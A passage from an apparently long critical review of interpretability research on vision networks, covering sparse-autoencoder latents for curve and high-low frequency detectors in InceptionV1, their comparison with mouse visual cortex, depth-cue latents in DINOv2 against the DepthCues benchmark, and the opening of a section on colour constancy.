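An SAE might also fill a gap without finding anything new. Suppose two curve neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 20°, one centred on 60° and the other on 95°. A latent that adds their activations equally will have a single peak midway between them, at 77.5°. The sum of two equal bell curves has a single peak whenever their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Such a latent may still reflect how the network represents a curve at 77.5°, through activity shared between two neighbours.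 In that case, though, orientation is a continuous quantity that the neurons already cover between them, and the number of "curve features" depends on how finely the SAE divides the circle. If the gap were wider than two standard deviations, an equal mixture of the neurons on either side would have two peaks, so a single peak there would be better evidence that the SAE had found something new.

The double curve result has a similar weakness. Suppose that a left curve raises neuron 359 by 3 and an ordinary curve neuron by 4. Two latents that each copy one neuron need activations of 3 and 4, so the penalty applies to a total of 7. One latent that points in the combined direction needs an activation of only √(3² + 4²) = 5 and reconstructs the activity equally well. A heavier penalty therefore encourages a separate latent for any pattern of activity that recurs often, whether or not the rest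 of the network uses it as a unit. We would expect the split if the neuron carried two features, but it could also happen if the neuron carried one.

A baseline would help with both problems. Gorton could have counted how often random mixtures of neurons, or an SAE trained on an untrained InceptionV1, produce a clean peak in a gap. The paper has no such comparison and no overall score, such as the share of missing orientations that the SAE filled. Gorton calls it a very early report that offers examples, not a systematic defense of the general trend. The examples suit that purpose. Gorton looked at images across ten levels of activation and showed the most similar neuron beside each latent, so readers can see what the SAE added.

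### Features spread across branches

The test also covered only part of the layer. From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 applies filters of several sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs. To save computing time, Gorton trained the mixed3b SAE only on the branch with 5×5 filters, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best.

Later experiments, which Gorton added in an appendix, showed that this expectation was wrong. In an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, no latent lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated latents had about 80% of their positive weight there, and others had almost none. Curve latents were among the most concentrated, so Gorton had picked the most suitable branch for curves. The original latents still validly describe activity in the 5×5 branch, but an SAE trained only on that branch cannot find features that depend on several branches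 together.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with all branches included. Many latents were weighted towards one branch. Colour latents in mixed4d drew heavily on a branch with 1×1 filters, and latents for animals facing left or right appeared in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c. However, one animal latent that Bozoukov counts as specialised had only about 40% of its weight in the 5×5 branch. That share is disproportionately high because the branch is smaller than the others, but most of the latent's weight is still in other branches. The evidence consists mainly of examples, and none of it concerns curves.

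### The return to single neurons

Gorton's test relied on the assumption that neurons like the double curve detector are evidence of superposition. Cammarata, who once shared that view, now argues in an essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The network's best-known mixed neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

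The essay's main evidence from vision comes from retrained networks. Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata then retrained the network with architectural improvements that became common later, keeping its size and training data the same. He now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars.

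In the same news report, however, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts calls the essay little more than a hunch. Whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is also a human judgement, and Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one job.

Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE latents do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of expert-neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, though they accept that some have several. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the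 same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a piece of text) fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to interpret, an explanation of one prediction may involve a great many of them.

These arguments raise the standard an SAE has to meet on curves. The ten curve neurons in mixed3b were clear before anyone trained an SAE, so latents that copy them add little. The SAE's contribution has to come from the gaps it fills and the neurons it splits, and both results have more than one explanation.

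Shone and Dunlap suggest deciding between the explanations by looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One of their language-model neurons responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Tuning curves show only what activates a neuron. The SAE was right to split neuron 359 if the later layers of InceptionV1 combine it with other neurons to tell left curves from right curves. If they instead use it in the same way for both, perhaps as evidence of a round object, the neuron carries one feature and the SAE should not have split it.

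If larger networks have more specific neurons, some of Cammarata's retrained networks should have separate neurons for the two curves that share neuron 359, and perhaps neurons at the orientations missing from the original. A researcher could also plot the same tuning curves for those networks and compare the peaks with those of Gorton's latents.

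## High-low frequency detectors, found in networks before brains

Physiologists described curvature neurons in V4 long before anyone found curve neurons in InceptionV1. But interpretability researchers unexpectedly found high-low frequency detectors, units that detect a change from fine to coarse detail, in the same network before neuroscientists reported a similar pattern in the visual cortex of mice.

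Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats per unit of distance, usually per degree of visual angle. Narrow stripes have a higher spatial frequency than broad ones, and a photograph of fur contains far more high-frequency detail than one of a clear sky. According to *Cumulative inhibition in neural networks*, most neurons in mouse visual cortex respond best at about 0.1 cycles per degree. At that frequency, one cycle covers about 10°, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length.

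### Fifteen units in InceptionV1

A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail and the other only coarse structure. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that these units had confused them at first, and presented them as a useful visual feature they had not anticipated. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) then studied the fifteen they had found among the 256 units of mixed3a, the layer just before the one with the curve neurons.

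Feature visualization produced a contrast between fine and coarse patterns every time, even when the team optimized for variety. The photographs that most activated one unit included a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers, both against blurred backgrounds. They also included the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. The unit therefore responds to some frequency changes that are not object boundaries.

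For the tuning curves, the team drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the image through a full circle and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the effect of rotation did not depend on one arbitrary choice of patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360°. (A half-turn is not enough here, because it swaps the fine and coarse sides.)

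### How the network builds and uses them

Tuning curves don't show how the network computes such a feature. It could combine earlier units that already detect oriented contrasts in texture. Or it could use units that respond to texture at any orientation, placing those for fine texture on one side and those for coarse texture on the other.

To find out, Schubert's team looked at the weights from the preceding layer. Let W(p, j) be the effect on a detector of earlier unit j at position p. The team approximated these weights as

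W(p, j) ≈ s_H(p) h(j) + s_L(p) l(j)

using a form of non-negative matrix factorization. The numbers h(j) and l(j) are zero or positive and show how strongly unit j belongs to each of two groups. The numbers s_H(p) and s_L(p), which can be negative, give each group's effect at each position.

The team found the same two groups for every detector, and only their spatial arrangement differed. When tested on images filled with a single frequency, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. This supports the second design.

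In an idealized detector for fine detail on the left and coarse structure on the right, s_H is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and s_L is the opposite. Its preferred pattern scores 1 + 1 = 2, a uniformly fine texture scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the mirror image of the preferred pattern scores −2. The real weights were close to this symmetry. InceptionV1 passes these connections through a small number of channels, which may have made the two groups unusually clean, but the team found similar groups in networks without that bottleneck.

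The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight take part in boundary detection. One of these, unit 345, detects vertical boundaries from several kinds of evidence, including edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. High-low frequency detectors excite it whichever side has the finer detail. Gorton's test lacks this kind of evidence from later layers for the double curve neuron. Schubert's team adds that blur can be a cue to depth, and later work found spatial frequency among the depth latents of the vision model DINOv2.

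Similar units appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always 29% to 33% of the way through the layers. The team also found candidates in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, so the feature is unlikely to be a quirk of InceptionV1. However, all the networks are convolutional, and the evidence consists of selected examples, with no count of these units in each network and no untrained baseline.

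### Varied images for mouse neurons

The biological finding began as a conference poster. In *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022) reported that many mouse V1 neurons tolerate shifts of a pattern within one part of the receptive field. The poster's abstract does not mention spatial frequency. The full study by Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026.

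The study extends a method from Walker, Sinz and their colleagues, who trained a network model on recorded responses and used it to compute the image that would most excite each neuron. For the new study, researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, their model's predictions for new photographs had a median correlation of 0.71 with the measured responses, after correction for noise.

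Instead of one image per neuron, Ding and colleagues computed twenty, which they call varied exciting inputs (VEIs). Their algorithm minimises

L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ minᵢⱼ d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here n is 20, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalises any image predicted to produce less than 85% of r*. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes apart the two most similar images in the set. If the algorithm rewarded the average distance instead, the images could form a few clusters.

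Ding and colleagues checked the procedure on simulated cells, where they knew the answer. A simulated simple cell gave nearly identical Gabor patterns, and a simulated complex cell gave Gabor patterns with different phases. Many real neurons gave neither result. For these neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across all twenty VEIs, while the other part varied like random crops from a single texture. They call this bipartite invariance.

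They tested the description by building new images that had the fixed part of the most exciting image on one side and random crops of a computed texture on the other. In live mice, these two-part images produced 86% of the response to the VEIs. Images made entirely of texture crops produced only 31%, so the neurons don't tolerate shifts everywhere. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the VEIs produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, below the predicted 85%. The researchers also altered the most exciting image in random directions, keeping it closer to the original than any VEI was. These images produced 55% of the VEI response, so the neurons tolerate some changes much better than others.

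Both parts of the image contribute to the response. The most exciting image produced 74% of its usual response with the fixed part blanked out, and 33% with the texture part blanked out. Most of the neurons in the live tests were chosen for the diversity of their VEIs, but a random sample of well-modelled neurons gave similar results. The researchers also found similar levels of invariance when they recorded from V1 with electrodes in six other mice, so the invariance is unlikely to be an artefact of calcium imaging.

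### The evidence on frequency

The resemblance to InceptionV1 depends on the spatial frequencies of the two parts. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77% had a higher median frequency in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5% showed the reverse. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences between the two parts.

Ding and colleagues then used the model to test whether frequency affects the response. They replaced one part of the most exciting image with thousands of crops from photographs and computed the predicted responses. Higher frequencies in the texture part correlated with stronger responses in 65% of neurons, and lower frequencies in the fixed part did so in 79%. But the median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14, so median frequency accounts for about 1% and 2% of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response.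 Most of the variation must depend on other properties of the pattern.

The researchers got a clearer result from a more controlled test, in which they took the outlines of birds from a labelled set of photographs and filled bird and background with gratings. For 99.1% of the V1 neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single grating with no boundary.

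In the original bird photographs, the texture part tended to fall on the bird and the fixed part on the background. With gratings, the texture part followed the higher frequency, whether that was on the bird or behind it. The alignment with birds may therefore arise partly because photographers usually focus on the bird and leave the background blurred.

All these frequency tests were run in the model. In the Bernstein Network's press release *How mice see* (2026), Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model", because experiments in real mouse brains confirmed them. The experiments do confirm the two-part images, most of which presumably contained the frequency difference. But nobody tested a live neuron the way Schubert's team tested the units in InceptionV1, by varying the frequency on each side.

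### How similar the features are

| Property | Detectors in InceptionV1 | Neurons in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency contrast | Defines the whole family | Present in most neurons, often along with a difference in orientation |
| How common | 15 of 256 units in one layer | About 77% of sampled neurons have finer detail in the texture part |
| High-frequency side | Fine texture at almost any orientation | Random crops of a particular texture |
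| Low-frequency side | Coarse texture at almost any orientation | A particular pattern in a fixed position |
| Balance of the two sides | Nearly symmetrical weights | Blanking the texture part reduces the response far more |
| Construction | Two groups of earlier units on opposite sides | Unknown |
| Later use | Mainly boundary detection | Not traced |

Both features involve a frequency contrast and probably help with the same task, but the mouse neurons are much more specific. When Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one computed for another neuron, the response fell to 74%. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. A high-low frequency detector, however, gets its input from groups of units that respond to fine or coarse texture in general.

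The difference in how common they are is harder to interpret. The 77% includes neurons with only a slight bias towards finer detail in one part, so it does not mean that three-quarters of mouse V1 neurons are high-low frequency detectors. "High" is also relative, because the model's images could not represent anything finer than about a quarter of a cycle per degree. They were 64 pixels wide and represented a monitor that spanned about 124° of the mouse's view.

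Ding and colleagues studied the wiring of mouse V1 using recordings and electron microscopy of the same tissue. Neurons tended to connect to neurons with more diverse VEIs than their own. The diversity score increased by an average of 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. The analysis included only 19 sending neurons, too few to show which inputs supply the two parts of a receptive field.

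Neither study ran the same test on both systems. Computing VEIs for the fifteen detectors would show whether their low-frequency side also needs a fixed pattern, and would require no animals.

### What the order of discovery is worth

When a biological finding comes first, interpretability researchers know what they hope to see. They can keep adjusting a method until the expected result appears, or report the one unit in hundreds that resembles it. Schubert's team could not have done this with the mouse neurons, because those neurons were not reported until a year later. The match is therefore stronger evidence than one found by searching a network for a known type of neuron.

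The order of discovery does less to rule out influence on the biological side, where researchers could have known about InceptionV1. *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, one of the researchers on the 2026 mouse study, for discussing possible connections with neuroscience. Sanborn is not listed on the first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), and the formula for the VEIs does not refer to frequency. Knowledge of the network feature could have influenced which follow-up analyses the team ran and how they described the results, but it is unlikely to have produced the two-part images.

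*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* makes the comparison a little more cautiously in its published version than in its April 2025 version. The earlier abstract ended by suggesting that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems, which the published abstract leaves out. The published discussion section keeps the comparison, but it describes a property that "closely parallels" the network detectors instead of a "striking resemblance". It still suggests that the feature may be common to both kinds of system.

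The resemblance could also be a coincidence, since researchers have described many features in networks and many kinds of neuron in animals. If interpretability researchers had reported 20 unexpected features, and each had an independent 5% chance of resembling some later biological finding by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For a single feature chosen in advance, the chance would be 5%.

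*Zoom In* came close to predicting that high-low frequency detectors would be found in brains. Olah and colleagues hypothesized that similar features form in different networks, which they called universality. They wrote that if researchers used artificial networks to predict a feature that biologists then found, this would be extremely strong evidence for the hypothesis, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. But nobody registered a prediction that named a species, a brain area or a measurement, or specified what would count as failure. If the neurons had been found in monkey V4 instead of mouse V1, people would probably have counted that as a success too.

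Both studies also computed images using a convolutional network, and Ding and colleagues adapted their image synthesis from feature visualization. A bias in such networks could in principle have made the results look more alike. For the two-part structure, the live tests are evidence against such a bias, as are the similar VEIs from a different model architecture. For the frequency contrast, the best evidence against it is that simulated simple and complex cells showed little of the contrast under the same procedure.

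The feature was also less surprising to vision scientists than to interpretability researchers. As Ding and colleagues point out, psychologists reported in the 1980s that people often see the region with the higher spatial frequency as the object and the other as the background. It is unclear whether primates have single neurons like those in mice, and Ding and colleagues call for a comparison. The images that Fu and colleagues computed for macaque V1 mostly looked like Gabor functions, so a primate version might be rarer or lie in a later area.

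Even a clear negative result in primates would not undermine the finding about InceptionV1, because the evidence for it comes from that network's own tuning curves and weights. For the same reason, the detectors could serve as a known answer for testing SAEs without assuming that the network shares a property with human vision. An SAE trained on all of mixed3a should have latents for the detectors, and if it did not, the failure would be hard to attribute to the network.

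## Depth cues in the vision model DINOv2

A change from fine to coarse detail can be a sign of depth, because photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report latents in DINOv2 that respond to such changes, and others that they link to perspective and to shadow. They conclude that these three groups match principles of visual neuroscience. The established finding to compare them with is the list of cues that people use to judge depth with one eye. These cues are present in the image, so DINOv2 could use them but may not.

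### Judging depth with one eye

A photograph is flat, so viewers have to infer depth from what is in it. Several cues follow from one rule of projection: an object of size H at distance Z has an image of size fH/Z, where f is the distance from the lens to the sensor or retina. Doubling the distance halves the image. The main single-eye cues are these:

- Linear perspective: parallel lines draw together in the image as they recede, and would meet at a vanishing point.
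- Relative size: of two objects of similar real size, the farther one covers a smaller angle at the eye.
- Elevation, or relative height: for an eye at height h above level ground, a point at distance Z appears fh/Z below the horizon, so the base of a farther object is higher in the picture.
- Texture gradient: the elements of an even texture, such as the stones of a path, look smaller and more crowded with distance.
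- Occlusion: a nearer object hides part of a farther one.
- Shading and shadow: a surface's brightness depends on the angle at which light strikes it, and an object's shadow shows where it stands relative to the surface behind or below it.
- Defocus blur: a lens focuses at one distance Z₀, and a point at distance Z spreads into a disc whose diameter is proportional to |1/Z − 1/Z₀|.

Occlusion gives the order of objects in depth, whereas texture gradients give the orientation of surfaces, according to *Binocular Information Improves the Reliability and Consistency of Pictorial Relief* (2022). *Blurring the boundary between models and reality* (2023) groups linear perspective, size and texture gradients, and height in the visual field together because they all shrink towards a vanishing point on the horizon wherever the viewer looks. Blur, however, depends on where the lens focuses, so the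 same wall can be sharp or blurred.

Cues in the same class tend to occur together. A tiled floor has converging lines, shrinking tiles and elevation, so a latent that is active on tiled floors could be responding to any of the three. Vision scientists nevertheless treat them as separate cues. For example, *The contribution of linear perspective cues and texture gradients* (2019) examines how each cue affects the apparent size of objects in a drawn corridor.

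Textbook lists also vary. An open textbook from the City University of New York begins with relative height, relative size, occlusion and linear perspective. Oxford University Press' *Monocular Depth Cues*, a teaching exercise, covers seven cues found in pictures, including familiar size and aerial perspective (the haze over distant things) but neither shading nor blur. *Effectiveness of shading and linear perspective cues in eliciting three-dimensional perception* (2025), a study of dogs, counts shading as a pictorial cue. *Augmenting Performance*, a review of displays for surgeons, cites a well-known list of nine cues, some of which need two eyes or movement. A researcher naming a depth latent therefore has at least nine or ten cues to choose from.

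### From 32,000 latents to three clusters

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It learned from 142 million images without labels or depth measurements, yet researchers can read depth from its tokens quite accurately. Developers built the depth-estimation system Depth Anything V2 on it. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on DINOv2's successor, reports state-of-the-art relative depth estimates with the newer model in the same pipeline.

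Fel and colleagues studied the base version of DINOv2, which produces 261 tokens of 768 numbers for each image. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents, eight of them active per token. Ordinary SAEs often return different dictionaries when researchers train them twice on the same data. To reduce this problem, the team used an archetypal SAE, in which every direction dᵢ has to be a weighted average of real activations:

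dᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ cⱼ, with sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1

The cⱼ are 128,000 typical activations found by clustering tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images. The constraint prevents the SAE from using directions far from anything the network produces.

The trained SAE explained more than 88% of the variance and its dictionary is stable, but a method can return the same wrong dictionary every time. The SAE selects its active latents with BatchTopK, and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE recovered almost none of the planted directions in one test by Korznikov's group. Nobody has reported how the archetypal version does on that test.

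To find the latents that matter for depth, the team used a linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers train to read some property from activations. In the conference version of the paper, published in 2026, Fel and colleagues specify that they trained it on NYU Depth, a standard set of indoor scenes with measured depth. Replacing the activation x by the SAE's sum shows how much each latent contributes to a probe output with weights w:

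w·x ≈ w·b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w·dᵢ)

A latent's score is its average activation times w·dᵢ, so a latent scores highly if it is often active and its direction aligns with the probe's weights. The score shows what the probe relies on, but not whether the latent detects a depth cue. In pictures of rooms, for example, a latent for windows might score well because windows tend to be on the far wall.

The team took the 100 highest-scoring latents and measured how five manipulations of the image changed their activations.

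| Manipulation | Intended effect | Cluster described as sensitive to it |
|---|---|---|
| Local median blurring | Suppress shadows | Shadow, and local frequency change |
| Global blur | Remove fine detail | Local frequency change |
| High-pass filtering | Emphasise geometric patterns | Perspective |
| Soft edge enhancement | Keep contours | None |
| Geometric warping | Distort perspective | Perspective |

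This gave each latent a profile of sensitivities. The team then plotted the latents with UMAP, which places items with similar profiles near each other on a flat map, and saw three clusters. They labelled the clusters projective geometry (perspective), shadow, and local frequency transitions, based on what the latents in each cluster responded to and on typical images for each cluster.

### Labels chosen after the clustering

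The clusters are evidence that different manipulations disturb different depth-related latents. It is harder to support the claim that the clusters correspond to three classical cues, partly because the choice of manipulations limited what the team could find. The manipulations were meant to affect shadows, fine detail, contours and perspective, and three of those four became the names of clusters. No manipulation targeted occlusion, relative size or elevation, so the analysis could not have identified any latents as representing those cues.

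The shadow label depends mainly on median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. In a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 50, 10, 10, a three-pixel median filter removes the bright dot, because the median of 10, 50 and 10 is 10. But it doesn't change the gradual ramp 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or the sharp edge in 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10. So the filter removes small dots of texture but keeps soft lighting and the border of a broad shadow. A wider filter removes larger details, including narrow shadows, but it still removes them by size, regardless of whether the darkness comes from lighting or paint. The 2026 version nevertheless says that median blurring "removes shadows".

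High-pass filtering removes gradual changes in brightness, so it should strongly affect any latent that responds to soft lighting, but Fel and colleagues associate sensitivity to this filter with the perspective cluster instead. Warping isn't specific to perspective either, because it also bends the outlines of objects, so it could affect a latent for the shape of a chair.

Fel and colleagues have changed their name for the third cluster. Their paper calls it "local frequency transitions" and cites the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and similar neurons in mice. Their November 2025 blog post calls it "texture-gradient cues" and compares it to blur and to bokeh, the soft background of a photograph taken with a wide aperture. Texture gradients and blur are different cues, and they can suggest opposite depths. An evenly textured surface shows finer detail in the image as it recedes,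 whereas a background beyond the point of focus loses fine detail. Coarse detail therefore suggests a nearer surface in the first case and a farther one in the second. Frequency can also change without indicating anything about depth, as it does where fur meets a smooth wall. "Local frequency transitions" is the better name because it describes what the latents respond to without implying one of these explanations.

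Many of the 100 latents did not fit one label. Fel and colleagues write in the main text that some latents respond to several kinds of manipulation, in the appendix that many do, and in the blog post that most do but a subset is strongly selective. The cues often occur together, so mixed latents are not necessarily a fault in the SAE, but the three distinct families then describe only the clearest cases. The team also plotted the directions of the 500 highest-scoring depth latents and found two groups, while 500 random latents showed no structure. They suggest that the two groups may reflect the three cue families, but don't explain why there are two groups rather than three.

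They report no similar control for the labels, although a rough calculation shows why one is needed. Suppose that a person who knows the textbooks could give any cluster of latents a plausible cue name with probability 0.7 (an invented number), whether or not the cluster reflected a real cue. If the three clusters are independent, all three would get a name by chance 34% of the time (0.7³). Suppose also that the method is as likely to be sound as not, and that a sound method would give three matches with probability 0.8. Three matches then raise confidence in the method from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.34), or 0.70. If the team had instead written down in advance which cue each cluster would respond to, and a blind guess had one chance in seven of being right, three correct predictions would happen by chance only 0.3% of the time and would raise confidence to more than 0.99. Researchers could replace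 the invented 0.7 with an estimate by asking people to label clusters of random latents.

The depth cues come from geometry, optics and psychophysics, and the team did not compare any latent with recordings from neurons, so "visual neuroscience" is also not quite the right standard of comparison. The blog post extends the parallel to animals, and there is evidence that other species use some of the same cues. *Pictorial depth cues elicit the perception of tridimensionality in dogs* (2024) cites experiments in which pigeons used shading and perspective, and infant chimpanzees used shading. These behavioural results do not show that a brain keeps the cues in separate groups, as the clusters suggest DINOv2 does. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Fel and colleagues weakened "matching" visual neuroscience principles to "aligning with" them, but the conference's page for *Into the Rabbit Hull*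 still uses "matching".

### Six cues tested without an SAE

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) started instead from six depth cues that people use. For their benchmark, *DepthCues*, they built a task for each cue and tested 20 vision models. The benchmark, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, does not involve an SAE.

The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a small network, also called a probe, to solve the task from the model's activations. For tasks about regions of an image, they averaged the activations over each region, and if the task compared two regions, they gave the probe the difference between the averages. For the horizon and vanishing-point tasks, they used a probe that can draw on the whole image. They tried four layers of each model, kept the one that did best on separate validation images, and repeated the final test five times. DINOv2's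 results were:

| Cue | Task | Score | Rank among 20 models | Best layer of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon line | 79.1% | 2 | 12 |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object | 84.0% | 2 | 9 |
| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object | 79.9% | 2 | 9 |
| Perspective | Find the main vanishing point | 94.5% | 4 | 12 |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in reality | 83.6% | 1 | 12 |
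| Texture gradient | Decide which of two regions of a surface is nearer | 80.3% | 10 | 6 |

For elevation and perspective, the score is the share of images in which the answer was close enough to the correct line or point. Each of the other four tasks has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Danier and colleagues tried a sample of the tasks themselves and got 95% right.

A trained probe can sometimes solve a task while using little information from the model. One check was to replace the model's activations with image coordinates, which shows how well a probe can do from the positions of the regions alone. A second check was to use the same kinds of probe on other models. CLIP scored 28% on the horizon task and 62% on shadows, so the probes evidently cannot extract the answers from just any activations, and DINOv2 could have failed these tasks too.

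The texture-gradient task isolates its cue most cleanly. Danier and colleagues used 3D software to render slanted flat surfaces with varied textures. They flipped images at random so that the higher region was not always the farther one. Models trained on several views of the same scene did best, and CroCo scored highest at 92.4%. DINOv2 scored well above chance, but Danier and colleagues describe it as capturing the depth cues except for texture gradient. This fits poorly with the blog post's use of "texture gradient" as the name for one of the three clusters. The cluster may still be real, because DINOv2 could represent blur or texture boundaries well and yet be mediocre at judging a slanted surface.

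The perspective test has only 150 images, so the 2.4-percentage-point gap between DINOv2 and the best model amounts to fewer than four images. The size task tests whether a model has information about objects' real sizes, which the size cue requires, but not whether it uses image size to infer distance. A model that recognises a van and a car could answer from what it has learned about vans and cars in general.

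### From a list of cues to a known answer

Expecting DINOv2 to have a latent for every cue on the textbook list relies on the shared-property assumption. DepthCues makes that assumption safer by testing DINOv2 for each cue separately, with tasks and correct answers that Danier and colleagues fixed without reference to any SAE. The probe results therefore make a missing latent stronger evidence against the SAE, though nobody can quantify exactly how much stronger.

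They also show that DINOv2 ranks first or second on size, elevation and occlusion, none of which appears among the three clusters from the SAE analysis. None of the five manipulations tested for those cues, so the SAE's dictionary may still contain latents for them. Fel and colleagues found latents for object boundaries when they studied segmentation. They also found a few latents that mark a token's position, such as the bottom of the image. A latent for the bottom of the image could supply part of the elevation cue, because the lower part of an upright photograph usually shows nearer ground. Vision scientists separate such cues by changing one while holding the rest constant, which is easier with rendered scenes than with photographs. The same approach would work on latents.

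Even when a probe detects a depth cue, there may be no single latent for an SAE to find. Danier and colleagues mostly used probes that can combine activations in non-linear ways, whereas an SAE represents features as directions. When they tried linear probes on DINOv2, accuracy fell only slightly for size and texture gradient but dropped almost to chance for light and shadow. This may be because the shadow probe receives the difference between the activations for an object and for a shadow, and a good match could mean a difference near zero. Differences of +3 and −3 would then both indicate a mismatch, but a linear probe cannot score both of them lower than a difference of zero. The result suggests that no single direction represents which object a shadow belongs to, so an SAE with no latent for this could be correct. There could still be a latent that is active on shadows.

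The probes also don't show whether anything uses the information to estimate depth, but Danier and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it matters. Across the 20 models, performance on every cue had a moderate to high correlation with accuracy at depth estimation, and a low correlation with accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. They also trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks, which improved performance on texture gradient most, by 9.4 percentage points in the last layer. They then trained a linear depth probe on the old and new activations together. Accuracy on NYU Depth rose from 87.8% to 88.5%, while adding random noise in place of the new activations gave 87.6%, and using the new activations alone gave 87.1%. The benefit was small, perhaps because DINOv2 had already learned most of what the tasks teach.

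Good depth estimation may also depend on information outside the known human depth cues. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked about 3,600 people to judge distances in roughly 1,300 photographs, each with 16 marked points, and kept the answers of about 3,000 people after screening. Half the photographs showed indoor scenes and half showed street scenes. They compared people's errors with those of 69 depth-estimation models, after removing what the true depth could explain. People's errors were highly consistent, with an average correlation between random halves of the participants of 0.89 outdoors and 0.92 indoors. Most models' errors resembled people's to some degree, but far less closely than people's errors resembled one another's. The most accurate models were not the most human-like, and their errors were more like one another's. A model's likeness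 to people indoors was only weakly related to its likeness outdoors (a correlation of 0.28).

Those models, unlike DINOv2, were trained to estimate depth, and errors alone are not enough to identify which cues a model used. But accurate models may well weigh the familiar cues differently from people, or use regularities that people ignore. An SAE trained on such a model could find latents that encode depth but match no textbook cue, and a researcher who labelled them from the list of human depth cues would mislabel or overlook them.

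## Colour constancy and the hue circle

People judge the colours of surfaces well, but not perfectly. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the illumination. A white page sends bluish light to the eye in open shade and yellowish light under a lamp, but people see a white page in both cases. Vision scientists use the term "colour constancy" to describe how a surface keeps its apparent colour when the light reaching the eye changes.

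Human colour constancy is only partial, and experiments disagree about its extent. Perfect constancy can't be achieved from the light alone, because the eye's three types of cone reduce every spectrum to three numbers, which are too few to separate the surface from the illumination with certainty. Researchers testing for constancy therefore have to specify whether they are comparing responses with the physical surface or with what people see. If a grey card looks slightly pink to people under reddish light, a latent that responds to it exactly as it does in daylight matches the physical surface but not human perception.

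### A network that names surface colours

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, trained networks to give the physically correct answer by identifying which of 1,600 Munsell chips (standard colour samples) matched the surface of an object in a rendered scene. Each scene showed one of 2,115 shapes floating in a room, with the same six coloured patches on the back wall as possible cues to the colour of the light. The team rendered each chip under 279 natural illuminations, which made 446,400 images, and converted the spectra into human cone responses.

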